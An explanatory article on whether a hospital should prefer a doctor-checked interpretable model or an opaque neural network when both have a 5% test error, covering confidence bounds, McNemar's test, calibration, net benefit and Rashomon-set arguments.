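# Choosing between an interpretable model checked by a doctor and an opaque neural network with the same test error

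## What are the two models, and what is the choice between them?

A diagnostic or risk model is a computer program that takes facts about a patient, such as age, blood results or a scan, and returns a label (ill or healthy) or a probability of illness. In a 2023 survey of US hospitals, about 65% reported having artificial intelligence or predictive models connected to their electronic records, according to MedTech Dive. Some of these models are interpretable, meaning a person can read the whole calculation. Others are deep neural networks, whose calculation is too long and complex for anyone to follow, even when every number is visible. People often call these opaque networks black boxes.

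Suppose a hospital has two models for the same disease, an interpretable model and an opaque neural network. A doctor has read and approved the interpretable model, but no one can read the network. The hospital tested both on the same 2,000 patients, 200 of whom were ill, and each model got 100 patients wrong. The hospital can use only one. The choice depends on whether the doctor's review is a reason to prefer the interpretable model, or whether the tie already shows that the two are equally good.

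Both counts of 100 errors are for the finished models. If the doctor removed something from the interpretable model after reading it, the hospital counted the errors after the removal. Otherwise, the hospital would be comparing the network with a model it would never use on patients.

### Where the 5% comes from

Engineers trained both models on the records of past patients whose outcomes were known, rather than writing the rules by hand. In training, an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside a model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. A model with enough adjustable numbers can do this by nearly memorising the patients, so a good score on them is weak evidence that it will classify new patients correctly. Engineers therefore keep some patients' records out of training, as the held-out test set, and measure the finished model on them once. The test error is the share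 of these patients whom the model classifies wrongly. For both models it is 100 out of 2,000, or 5%.

That figure carries over to next year's patients only if they resemble the test patients. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, notes that engineers typically get the training and test sets by splitting one collection of records at random. The two sets therefore resemble each other, but they may not resemble the patients who arrive after the hospital has bought a new scanner. The later magazine version of the paper gives the example of a collection of pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A classifier can label everything orange a basketball and still score well on the held-out pictures.

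Test error also combines two kinds of mistake, missed illnesses and false alarms. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients a model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it doesn't flag. If one of the hospital's models misses 50 of the 200 ill patients and raises 50 false alarms among the 1,800 healthy ones, its sensitivity is 75% and its specificity about 97%. A useless model can have a fairly low test error. One that called everybody healthy would find no illness, but it would be wrong on only 200 of the 2,000 patients, a test error of 10%. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians, gives the same warning about screening for rare conditions.

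Most models produce a score, and the hospital chooses the cut-off above which a patient counts as ill. Lowering the cut-off catches more ill patients but raises more false alarms. To judge the scores independently of any cut-off, researchers use the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random ill patient above a random healthy one. On the test set, this is (ties aside) the share of the 360,000 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient that the model puts in the right order. *Beyond AUC*, a guide to prediction models in cancer medicine, explains that an AUC of 0.5 means the model cannot tell the groups apart and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

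Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk will turn out to be ill. Halving every predicted risk would leave the ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but a doctor who relied on the halved risks would undertreat patients.

### A table and a network

A scoring table already in clinical use shows what "readable" can mean. The 2HELPS2B score estimates the risk that a hospital patient will have a seizure, from an electroencephalogram (EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity) and one fact from the patient's history. It is not one of the two models in the example, only the same kind of thing as the interpretable one. Hsiao, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units*, set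 out its items and points:

| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Brief rhythmic discharges that may be part of a seizure | 2 |
| Any of three specified periodic or rhythmic patterns | 1 |
| Sporadic epileptiform discharges (isolated spikes or sharp waves) | 1 |
| A periodic or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 per second | 1 |
| Extra rhythmic, sharp or fast activity on top of one of the three patterns | 1 |
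| A previous seizure | 1 |

A total of 0 means a seizure risk below 5%, a total of 1 about 12%, and 2 or more above 25%. A patient with a previous seizure and sporadic discharges scores 2, which puts them in the high-risk group, where the recommendation is at least 24 hours of monitoring. This is the entire model, so a neurologist who thinks a previous seizure deserves more than one point can see where to object.

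Now suppose a deep network did the same job from the raw recording. Hsiao and colleagues took 250 measurements a second from each of 21 electrodes, usually for 20 to 30 minutes, so a 20-minute recording contains about six million numbers. The network's first layer would multiply these numbers by weights fixed in training, add up the products in many different combinations, and apply a simple function to each sum, such as setting negative results to zero. Each later layer would do the same to the previous layer's results with its own weights, and the last would produce a single number, the predicted risk. Wang, Kaushal and Khullar (2020), in *Should health care demand interpretable artificial intelligence or accept “black box” medicine?*, speak of "millions of parameters". The hospital could print every one of them, but a typical weight doesn't correspond to anything a neurologist has a word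 for, and the effect of changing it depends on the others.

The contrast is a little unfair to the network, though, because the table starts from findings such as "sporadic epileptiform discharges", which somebody has to recognise in the recording. In the study by Hsiao and colleagues, a neurologist reported on each EEG and an epilepsy specialist reviewed the report. These two people did much of the hard work, and nobody can inspect their reasoning directly either.

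### What counts as readable

Lipton's paper is the standard attempt to sort out what people mean by interpretability, and its main division is between transparency and post hoc explanation. Transparency concerns how the model itself works. Lipton distinguishes three levels of it:

- Simulatability: a person can take the inputs and work through every step to the prediction in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability: each input, number and step has a meaning that a person can grasp on its own.
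- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove that it will settle on a single solution.

The seizure score has the first two. Nobody can simulate a large deep network, and its training procedure lacks the kind of proof available for linear models, which add up weighted inputs.

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output, added afterwards without changing the model. It may be a sentence, a heat map over the parts of an image that influenced the result, or a set of similar past cases. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such an explanation as a second model that imitates the first, and points out that the imitation must fail somewhere, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence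 for Medicine*, Lipton complains that people look through the pictures and pick the one that shows what they had hoped to see. Adding a heat map to the hospital's network would not make the network interpretable in the sense used here.

Lipton doubts that linear models and short rules are interpretable while neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of inputs, or an enormous decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact network. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to perform as well as a network, which can work from nearly raw measurements, and those processed inputs no longer make sense to a reader. Even a weight that looks simple can mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

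Readability also depends on the reader. Ordish and Hall (2020), in *Black box medicine and transparency*, observe that the same model may be clear to one person and opaque to another who has the same information. They add that the experiments in which people found decision trees and rules comprehensible recorded their impressions but did not test their understanding. This example therefore assumes that the doctor who reviewed the interpretable model could work through its whole calculation and knew what each input meant.

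### Three differences in one comparison

The hospital's two models differ in more than one respect, and a preference for the interpretable one might rest on any of them.

A simple model can be less exposed to typing mistakes because it needs fewer inputs. COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130. Rudin calculates that if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake (about 73%, if the mistakes are independent). She reports that a model of three rules, using only age and the number of past crimes, predicts re-arrest equally well. This model would still be less exposed to typing mistakes even if nobody ever read its rules.

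Simple models are usually easier to read than complex ones, but there are exceptions in both directions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes deep networks that classify an image by comparing part of it with part of a training image. They display the comparison, so a person can follow at least some of the reasoning. Lipton's linear model with thousands of inputs is simple in form but unreadable in practice. Secrecy can also make a model a black box, as with COMPAS, whose owner keeps the formula private. Publishing that formula might solve the problem, but publishing the weights of the hospital's network would not make its reasoning readable.

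Then there is the check. A doctor has reviewed one model and not the other, and this is a fact about the models' history. Reading is also not the only way to examine a model, since doctors can try an opaque one on patients chosen to expose its weaknesses. Readability and checking therefore give four combinations:

| | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A doctor has gone through the scoring table and corrected or approved it. | Software has produced a scoring table, and the hospital uses it without a doctor's review. |
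| Opaque | Doctors cannot read the network but have tested its behaviour on difficult cases. | The network arrives with its test error and nothing more. |

The hospital is comparing an interpretable model with a doctor's check (top left) to an opaque model without one (bottom right). If it prefers the interpretable model, the reason could be readability, the check, or both, and the hospital can't tell which from this comparison alone. Comparing models within a column would show the value of readability, and comparing them within a row would show the value of the check.

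Hospitals do use unchecked models. MedTech Dive reports that in the 2023 survey, only 61% of hospitals that used predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, which is a more basic step than having a doctor examine what a model has learned.

### Why the check is evidence and readability is not

Suppose the two readable models in the top row are the same scoring table, with the same points and the same 100 errors, but a doctor has reviewed only one. If the doctor changes nothing, every prediction stays the same and any dangerous item is still there. But the hospital now knows that someone who might have objected to a bad item went through the table without objecting. How informative this is about the model depends on how likely the doctor was to notice a fault. The hospital would not have this information if the table were readable but nobody had reviewed it.

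Rudin and colleagues make a similar point when they write that interpretable models "permit a decision of trust, rather than trust itself". A reader may well decide not to trust the model. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2023), Rudin recalls giving a power company in New York a model that relied on the number of neutral cables. The company's staff said that neutral cables should not be in the model, and the cause turned out to be a flaw in the database. The model had been readable from the start, but the flaw came to light only when people who knew about cables read it.

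Readability is still useful because it makes this kind of check possible and much easier. Lipton finds that people generally ask for interpretable models when they suspect that performance on the test set does not reflect the consequences of using the model. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes one case of this mismatch, the pneumonia network that its makers judged too dangerous for patients. People disagree about whether the hospital should have the same suspicion about a network with 100 errors in 2,000. One first reaction is the title of a talk by the computer scientist Rich Caruana, *Friends Don’t Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*. Lipton's paper presents the opposite reaction as a conditional. If trust is only confidence that a model will perform well, then a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy, and being able to read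 it serves no purpose.

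## What does an equal 5% test error show?

Lipton's conditional doesn't settle how confident the hospital can be that each model will perform well. The hospital needs to know each model's true error, the share of patients the model would get wrong over an endless supply of patients like those in the test set. It has only an estimate, based on 100 mistakes in a sample of 2,000. Next year's patients may also differ from the test patients, which is a separate problem.

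### How close the true error is to 5%

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) compares estimating a model's true error to estimating the bias of a coin from a series of tosses. A model with a true error of 5% is like a coin that lands on "wrong" one time in 20. In 2,000 tosses, it will land on "wrong" about 100 times, but seldom exactly 100. The typical deviation of the test error from the true error, called the standard error, is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 2,000), or about 0.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the 5% test error, from about 4% to about 6%. If many hospitals ran such a test and calculated their intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true error.

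This calculation uses the bell curve as an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality does without it. Take any model that engineers finished before anyone looked at the test set, n independent test patients, and a small probability δ. The chance that the test error and the true error differ by at least

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

is then no more than δ. With 2,000 patients and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 3 points either way, so the true error lies between about 2% and 8%. The range is wider because the inequality has to hold whatever the true error is, and counts vary most when the true error is near 50%. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, also uses a bound that takes account of how much the mistakes actually vary. With 95% confidence, it puts the true error at most 1.3 points above 5%, while the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality allows 2.7.

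Hoeffding's formula depends only on the number of patients and the chosen probability, so the margin is 3 points for both a six-item scoring table and a network with millions of weights. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) derives the guarantee for trained networks by treating the finished network as one fixed classifier and applying Hoeffding's inequality to it. If the test set was untouched, these statistics therefore give no reason to trust the table's 5% more than the network's for patients of the same kind, even though the table is simpler.

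### Why simplicity counts before the test

The suspicion is justified for the training error, though. Seldin's example is a model that predicts from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. If the algorithm can freely assign "even" or "odd" to each ID number, it will find an assignment that fits every student in the training data, but its predictions for all other students are only guesses. If those students make up at least half of the total, the model's true error is at least 25%, even though its training error is zero.

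The more candidate models an algorithm can choose from, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training patients by luck. For M candidates and n training patients, Seldin shows that with probability 1 − δ no model's true error exceeds its training error by more than √(ln(M/δ) / (2n)). This bound grows slowly with M, but M is enormous for families of complex models.

Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler explanation, has an exact counterpart here. Before seeing any data, the engineers give each candidate model a weight π, and the weights may add up to no more than 1. The allowance for each model is then √(ln(1/(πδ)) / 2n), so a model with a larger weight gets a tighter guarantee. Each simple model can have a larger weight because there are far fewer simple models than complex ones.

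For decision trees, the difference can be large. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has eight end points, which can be labelled "ill" or "healthy" in 2⁸, or 256, ways. A tree with ten levels has 1,024 end points and 2¹⁰²⁴ possible labellings. With 2,000 training patients and δ = 0.05, Seldin's bound puts the true error of the small tree at most 5 percentage points above its training error. For the large tree the limit is 42 points, so the guarantee is almost useless.

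Seldin notes that the weights may also express prior beliefs about which models are plausible. A doctor could therefore help set them, but only before training, so a review of the finished model cannot be used in this formula.

All of this compensates for the lack of a test set. *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) points out that Hoeffding's inequality fails when a model is evaluated on the patients used to build it, but holds when the evaluation patients are independent of the training patients. If the hospital tested both trees on 2,000 new patients, the one-sided allowance would be 2.7 points for each. Simplicity may have helped the engineers find a model with a 5% test error, but it isn't a further reason to believe that figure.

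### Equal totals on different patients

Two models with the same test error can still label patients differently. If each makes 100 errors, they may mislabel the same 100 patients and so agree on every test patient, or they may mislabel entirely different patients and disagree about 200.

This overlap determines how much the tie reveals about the difference between the models. The standard tool is McNemar's test, which compares two classifiers on the same patients. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains that only the discordant pairs matter, which here are the patients whom exactly one model gets wrong. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to be the one that is wrong about any such patient. When the first model alone is wrong about b patients and the second alone is wrong about c, the test statistic is (b − c)/√(b + c). Values beyond about 1.96 in either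 direction are unusual for equally good models.

Suppose the hospital's models share 30 errors and each makes 70 of its own. The statistic is zero, so there is no sign of a difference. But 140 coin tosses could easily have split some other way, and the 95% margin on the difference is 1.96 × √140, or about 23 patients. As a share of 2,000, this is 1.2 points. One model could be truly worse by that much, which would mean 120 extra mistakes for every 10,000 patients, and the hospital can't tell which model it would be. The margin changes with the overlap:

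| Errors the models share | Errors unique to each | Patients on whom they disagree | Margin on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 20 | 0.4 points |
| 30 | 70 | 140 | 1.2 points |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 1.4 points |

A cruder method treats the two test errors as if they came from separate groups of patients. It gives a margin of about 1.4 points in every row because it ignores the overlap. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich compared the methods in 1998 and preferred McNemar's test.

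With 140 disagreements, the split would have to reach 82 to 58 (112 errors against 88) for the models to differ significantly at the usual 5% level under McNemar's test. Even that split would just miss the 5% level under the exact version of the test, though it would pass under the less cautious "mid-p" version. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) describes the exact version as too cautious and recommends the mid-p version or the simple formula above. A larger test set would help more than a better formula. If the models kept disagreeing on 7% of patients, the hospital would need nearly 11,000 patients to bring the margin down to half a percentage point.

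### Missed illnesses and false alarms

So far every mistake has counted the same, but in medicine a missed illness usually does more harm than a false alarm. Suppose the hospital counts the two kinds of mistake separately and finds the following:

| | Missed illnesses | False alarms | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cost if a miss is as bad as 10 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20 | 80 | 90% | 95.6% | 280 |
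| Model B | 80 | 20 | 60% | 98.9% | 820 |

Both models have a test error of 5%, but model B's mistakes do almost three times as much harm. Model A is better whenever a miss is worse than a false alarm, and the models do equal harm only if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Either model could be the interpretable one, so this comparison favours neither kind of model in general.

Luck can't plausibly explain such a gap. *Compbdt*, an article about software for comparing diagnostic tests, describes the usual practice of comparing two tests' sensitivities on their own, for instance with McNemar's test on only the ill patients. Here the statistic would be at least 6. Smaller gaps are much harder to detect, because sensitivity depends on only 200 of the 2,000 patients. If each model had missed 50 of them, each sensitivity would be 75%, give or take about 6 percentage points.

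The ratio of 10 depends on the hospital and its patients, so another hospital might choose a different one. Seldin illustrates this with a fire alarm in a house worth 3 million Danish kroner, where calling the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner. Missing a fire there costs 1,500 times as much as a false alarm, and the ratio would be higher in a more expensive house with the same alarm.

Before rejecting model B, the hospital should try lowering its cut-off. The gap may disappear if the two models rank patients about equally well, but no cut-off will close it if model B gives many ill patients lower scores than most healthy ones. The best cut-off may well increase the test error. For example, a model with 10 missed illnesses and 150 false alarms would be wrong on 8% of patients, but its weighted error total would be 250, lower than model A's.

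The test error is even less informative when the disease is rarer. Classifying every patient as healthy gives a test error of 10% here. If only 100 of the 2,000 patients were ill, it would give 5%, the same as both models, at a cost of 1,000.

### Where to put the cut-off

When a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, flagging a patient is worthwhile if their risk is above 1/(10 + 1), or about 9%, the risk at which flagging and not flagging have equal expected harm. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* does the same calculation with a missed cancer counted as four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure and gets 1/(4 + 1), or 20%.

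Test error can mislead at such cut-offs. If 100 patients each have a true risk of 20%, a model that correctly predicts 20% flags them all and produces 80 false alarms. A model that wrongly predicts 5% flags nobody and misses the 20 ill patients. The second model has the lower test error, although at the hospital's ratio its 20 misses are as bad as 200 false alarms. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a measure improper if an incorrect model can beat the correct probabilities on average. By this standard, accuracy (one minus the test error) is improper at every clinically relevant cut-off other than 50%.

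Van Calster and colleagues use ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, to demonstrate the problem. In a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When they corrected the probabilities, the measures that reliably favour correct probabilities all improved. But accuracy at the recommended 10% cut-off got worse, so a hospital that judged the correction by test error would have rejected it.

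### Can the hospital use the predicted risks?

A cut-off of 9% makes sense only if about 9% of the patients with a predicted risk of 9% turn out to be ill, so the hospital also has to compare the models' calibration. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish several levels of calibration. At the lowest level, the average predicted risk matches the share of patients who turn out to be ill. The next level concerns the spread of the predictions, which the calibration slope measures. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the model overestimates high risks and underestimates low ones. A stricter level requires predicted and observed risks to agree at every predicted value. The strictest requires them to agree for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider practically unachievable.

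Calibration can distinguish between models, but it can be hard to summarise. In *Scalable Clinical Data Infrastructure and Comparative ML Evaluation for Hospitalisation Risk Prediction*, Aslam, Chapman and colleagues (2026) used British primary care records to predict emergency hospital admissions within a year for people aged 65 or over. They compared LASSO regression, which adds up weighted inputs and drops those that contribute little, with a deep network that also used the order and timing of medical events. On 63,347 held-out patients, the AUCs were 0.733 for the regression and 0.702 for the network. The calibration slopes were much further apart, at 0.817 and 0.391.

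Aslam and colleagues conclude that the regression is the better model to deploy, but the network had a slightly lower expected calibration error (0.008 against 0.013). This error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk across groups of patients. It can disagree with the calibration slope because most patients may be in groups where the gap is small, while predictions that are too extreme strongly affect the slope. The network's slope is also surprisingly low, since the researchers measured it after a recalibration meant to bring it close to 1. A plot of predicted against observed risks would be more useful to the hospital than either number, especially near the cut-off it intends to use. The regression also kept 548 inputs, so a doctor could hardly work through it as they could the seizure table.

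### Counting benefit instead of errors

Net benefit combines the models' correct detections and false alarms in one figure, using the hospital's own view of the harms. *Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* bases it on the same link between the cut-off and the ratio of harms. For a cut-off p, the formula is

net benefit = (true positives / n) − (false positives / n) × p/(1 − p)

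True positives are the ill patients whom the model flags, false positives are the healthy patients it flags, and n is the number of patients. The factor p/(1 − p) expresses the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the harm of a missed illness. At a cut-off of p = 1/11, the factor is 0.1, so 10 false alarms offset the benefit of detecting one illness.

Suppose models A and B both used this cut-off to produce their 100 errors. Model A found 180 ill patients and raised 80 false alarms, so it scored 0.090 − 0.004 = 0.086. Model B found 120 and raised 20, so it scored 0.060 − 0.001 = 0.059. The difference of 0.027 is equivalent to detecting 27 more illnesses per 1,000 patients with no additional false alarms. Flagging everybody would score 0.010 and flagging nobody would score 0, so both models are better than using no model.

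Doctors rarely agree on a single cut-off. Van Calster and colleagues report that clinicians from different countries suggested cut-offs from 5% to 40% for ADNEX. Decision curve analysis therefore plots each model's net benefit at every cut-off in the reasonable range. If one model's curve is higher throughout, the disagreement about harms doesn't affect the choice.

Under this formula, test error is the right thing to compare only when the cut-off is 50%, meaning that the hospital considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. The factor p/(1 − p) is then 1, and the net benefit is the share of patients who are ill minus the test error. Equal test errors therefore guarantee equal net benefit, which for both of the hospital's models would be 10% − 5%, or 0.05. However, 50% lies outside the range of cut-offs that the ADNEX clinicians proposed.

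### When the count itself is unreliable

Everything above assumes that nobody used the test set to shape or select either model. Seldin warns that calling data a test set doesn't make it one. In his example, a researcher tests one method, dislikes the result, trains a neural network instead and keeps it because it does better on the same test set. The network's test error is now biased low, because the researcher chose the network partly for a lucky score.

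The effect can be large enough to create a tie. Suppose engineers trained 20 networks, each with a true error of 6%, and reported only the one that did best on the 2,000 test patients. If the networks' errors were independent, the selected network would have a test error of about 5% on average. Real networks trained for the same task tend to fail on many of the same patients, so the advantage would usually be smaller. Seldin's correction, the same logarithm as before, raises Hoeffding's margin from 3.0 points to 4.1 for 20 models. This margin is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't estimate how far a particular test score falls below the true error.

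Reusing the test set can also make the interpretable model's error look lower than it is. Suppose the doctor removed an item from the scoring table, checked the new error count, then restored the item and tried removing another. Each check used the test set to choose a model. The hospital should ask how many versions of each model were tested on these patients. If there was more than one, or nobody remembers, it needs a new set of patients for the final count.

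The labels may be wrong too. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 records give the wrong diagnosis. If these are random slips, neither model can have learned them, so both models' true error is nearer 3% than 5%, and they are still tied. But if the doctors who made the diagnoses regularly overlooked a mild form of the disease, the training records contain the same mistake, and a model can learn to repeat it. A model that repeated all 40 wrong diagnoses would have 140 real errors, of which the hospital counted only 100. A model that got all 40 patients right would have 60 real errors, plus 40 correct answers that the hospital marked as wrong. The hospital would count 100 errors for each model and couldn't tell from those totals which one had repeated the doctors' mistake.

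To check the original diagnoses, the hospital could ask a second group of doctors to diagnose some of the patients again, without seeing the original diagnosis or either model's output. The doctors could start with the patients on whom the models disagree. They would also need to re-examine a random sample of the patients for whom both models matched the original diagnosis, because if that diagnosis was wrong, both models were counted as correct when they repeated it.

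## How often does an interpretable model match a deep network?

The hospital has a real choice only if an interpretable model can match a deep network's accuracy, and many engineers expect the network to be more accurate. In 2016 DARPA, the US military's research agency, published a chart in which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. Rudin objects that the chart's axes have no units and that it isn't based on data. She calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off.

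Her claim is mainly about data with meaningful features, such as age, blood pressure or the number of previous seizures. For such data, she writes, deep networks and large collections of decision trees often do no better than logistic regression, a linear model that returns a probability. The settings of a single algorithm can matter more than the choice between algorithms. The British study of emergency admissions by Aslam and colleagues fits this pattern, since the regression had a higher AUC than the deep network.

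Rudin concedes that images and sound recordings are different. Deep learning has brought large gains on both. A single pixel means nothing on its own, so a reader could not make sense of a table that awarded points for particular pixels.

As part of her evidence, she says she has never come across a high-stakes problem that needed a completely opaque model, but she specialises in building interpretable ones. She also argues that published comparisons exaggerate the gap. Reviewers often reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to tune their new method carefully and its rivals carelessly. That is plausible, though a researcher who hopes the interpretable model will win also has a reason to tune it more carefully than the opaque one.

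Comparisons on a fixed dataset may also miss part of the benefit of being able to interpret a model. In Rudin's work on New York's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The significant improvements came when the team interpreted the results, corrected the data and retrained the models, and the most accurate models it found this way were simple.

### A credit competition

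In 2018 the American credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition that asked entrants to build an opaque model to predict which borrowers would default, and then to explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted an additive model, which adds up separate contributions from the borrower's features and so needs no second model to explain it. It classified 73.8% of cases correctly and had an AUC of 0.806, against about 73% and 0.80 for the best opaque models. The team won a prize, and Rudin reports that interpretable and opaque models performed equally well on FICO's data.

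This is good evidence that an interpretable model can match opaque ones on a real problem, even when the organisers expected otherwise. But every model was wrong in more than a quarter of cases. People default because they lose a job or fall ill, and a credit file contains few early signs of either. If much of the outcome depends on things nobody recorded, a more complex model has little extra to learn. A tie at 26% error is therefore weaker evidence about the hospital's models, which are wrong on only 5% of patients.

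### Why an accurate readable model might exist

Rudin's explanation for such ties is the Rashomon set. The name comes from a 1950 film by Akira Kurosawa in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. The statistician Leo Breiman borrowed it for the many different models that can describe the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the set precisely. Let F be a class of models, let L(f) be the average loss (the penalty for bad predictions) of model f on the training patients, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest average loss. For a margin θ, the Rashomon set is

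R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, L is the training error. When the best model has a training error of 5% and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every model in the class with a training error of at most 6%.

The informal argument is that if a great many models are good, at least one of them is probably readable. Suppose that in a class of 100,000 models, 1% are good and 500 are readable. If the readable models are a random selection, the chance that none is good is about 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. Semenova and colleagues prove a result of this kind but call the random selection artificial, since nobody obtains scoring tables by drawing models at random from a more complex class.

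Another of their theorems does without the random selection. In slightly simplified form, it goes like this:

1. Take a complex class of models and a simple class inside it. For example, the complex class might contain all weighted sums of the inputs, and the simple class only those with a few whole-number weights.
2. Assume that every good complex model has a simple model within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models' predictions differ across patients.
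3. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that two models within δ of each other differ in loss by at most K × δ, for some fixed number K.
4. Choose complex models that are more than 2δ apart and whose loss is within θ − Kδ of the best. Each has a simple neighbour, and these neighbours are all different, because no model can be within δ of two models that are more than 2δ apart.
5. Each neighbour's loss is at most Kδ higher than that of its complex model, so it is within θ of the best. All the neighbours therefore belong to the Rashomon set.

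A larger Rashomon set has room for more complex models at this spacing, so it must contain more simple ones.

The argument depends mostly on its second step, that every good network has a readable model close to it. If that is true, the best network has one too, so an accurate readable model exists even if the Rashomon set is fairly small. The size of the set then determines only how many such models there are. But someone who doubts that readable models can match networks will also doubt the second step.

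Semenova and colleagues support it with known results about how well one kind of function can approximate another, but these results don't guarantee that the approximation is short enough to read. One covers functions that are constant on each of N regions, like a decision tree's predictions. When such a function approximates a fairly smooth function of d features, the bound on the error is proportional to N^(−1/d). With 10 features, halving the bound takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many regions, so a tree with eight end points would grow to more than 8,000.

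The third step is a problem for the hospital in particular, because test error is not smooth. If a network gives a patient a 9.1% risk and a scoring table gives 8.9%, a 9% cut-off puts the patient in different groups. A table whose risks closely follow the network's could therefore still have a different test error if many patients are near the cut-off. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice.

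They therefore looked for indirect evidence in 38 public tabular data sets. They trained five kinds of model on each, from logistic regression and single decision trees to large collections of trees. They estimated the size of the Rashomon set by sampling decision trees with seven levels. Where the set was relatively large, the five methods had training errors within about 5 percentage points of each other, and their errors on new data were similar to their training errors.

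This is only weak evidence for the theory, because none of the five methods was a deep network and 5 points is a wide margin for a hospital whose models have a 5% error. Semenova and colleagues also used 5 points as the margin for the Rashomon set. With that margin, the hospital's set would include even a model that classifies everybody as healthy, which has a 10% error.

The experiments do suggest a quick test, which is to try several very different algorithms on the same patients. If they do about equally well, the Rashomon set (the models with nearly the best accuracy) may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. But the models in a large set can behave differently on other patients, which is called underspecification.

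### Finding the model

Even when an accurate scoring table exists, it can be hard to find. Doctors have designed hundreds of scoring tables by hand, and Rudin describes a collaborator who spent months adding, removing and rounding items while trying to build one from data. A common shortcut is to round the weights of a logistic regression to whole numbers, but she reports that this tends to produce inaccurate tables.

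The alternative is to have an algorithm search for the best short model directly. In its simplest form, the algorithm minimises

share of training patients misclassified + λ × number of items

The number λ is the penalty for each extra item. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds an item only if the item reduces the training error by at least one percentage point, which means 20 fewer mistakes among 2,000 training patients.

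The search is hard because the points have to be whole numbers. If each of 20 candidate items can be worth any whole number of points from −10 to 10, there are 21²⁰ possible tables, or about 3 × 10²⁶. RiskSLIM, an algorithm by Berk Ustun and Rudin, can rule out large groups of tables without trying each one. Rudin reports that it finds the best table, or one close to it, within minutes when the number of features is moderate. It also helped the collaborator who had been working by hand, on a screening questionnaire for adult attention deficit hyperactivity disorder.

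Rudin admits that interpretable models can take more effort to build than opaque ones. Someone has to decide what counts as readable in the field, prepare meaningful features and solve a harder optimisation problem, and many organisations have no one trained to do this. A hospital may therefore find that the available network is better than the available scoring table, even though a table as good as the network could be built.

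### When readability costs accuracy

Nurses at Johns Hopkins hospitals score each patient's risk of falling with a table of 18 yes-or-no items. Its designers based the points on published evidence and clinical judgement rather than patient data. In *An interpretable data-driven approach to optimizing clinical fall risk assessment*, Ganjkhanloo, Springer and colleagues (2026) kept the table's form but had an algorithm choose new points. They required that no item lower a patient's score and that, for instance, an older age group never get fewer points than a younger one. For comparison, they trained an XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees, too many for a person to follow.

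The nurses' original table had an AUC of 0.86, the table with new points 0.91 and XGBoost, the opaque model, 0.94. The two new models also used 22 extra items from the patients' records, but without them the AUCs were only 0.01 lower. So the new points closed more than half of the gap in AUC between the original table and XGBoost. At the table's lower cut-off, the new points still flagged 95% of high-risk patients, while the share of low-risk patients flagged by mistake fell from 46% to 33%.

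XGBoost's remaining advantage could partly come from predicting what nurses do rather than which patients fall. Only 498 of some 54,000 hospital stays included a fall, and nurses take precautions with patients who seem likely to fall, which hides the risk. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues therefore labelled most patients by the precautions they received. Patients who regularly received at least six intensive measures in three days counted as high-risk, and those who received no more than one counted as low-risk. The researchers left out most of the stays in between, nearly 13,000. The low-risk group included 108 stays with a fall. When the researchers changed the number of measures that defined high risk, the readable score held up better than XGBoost.

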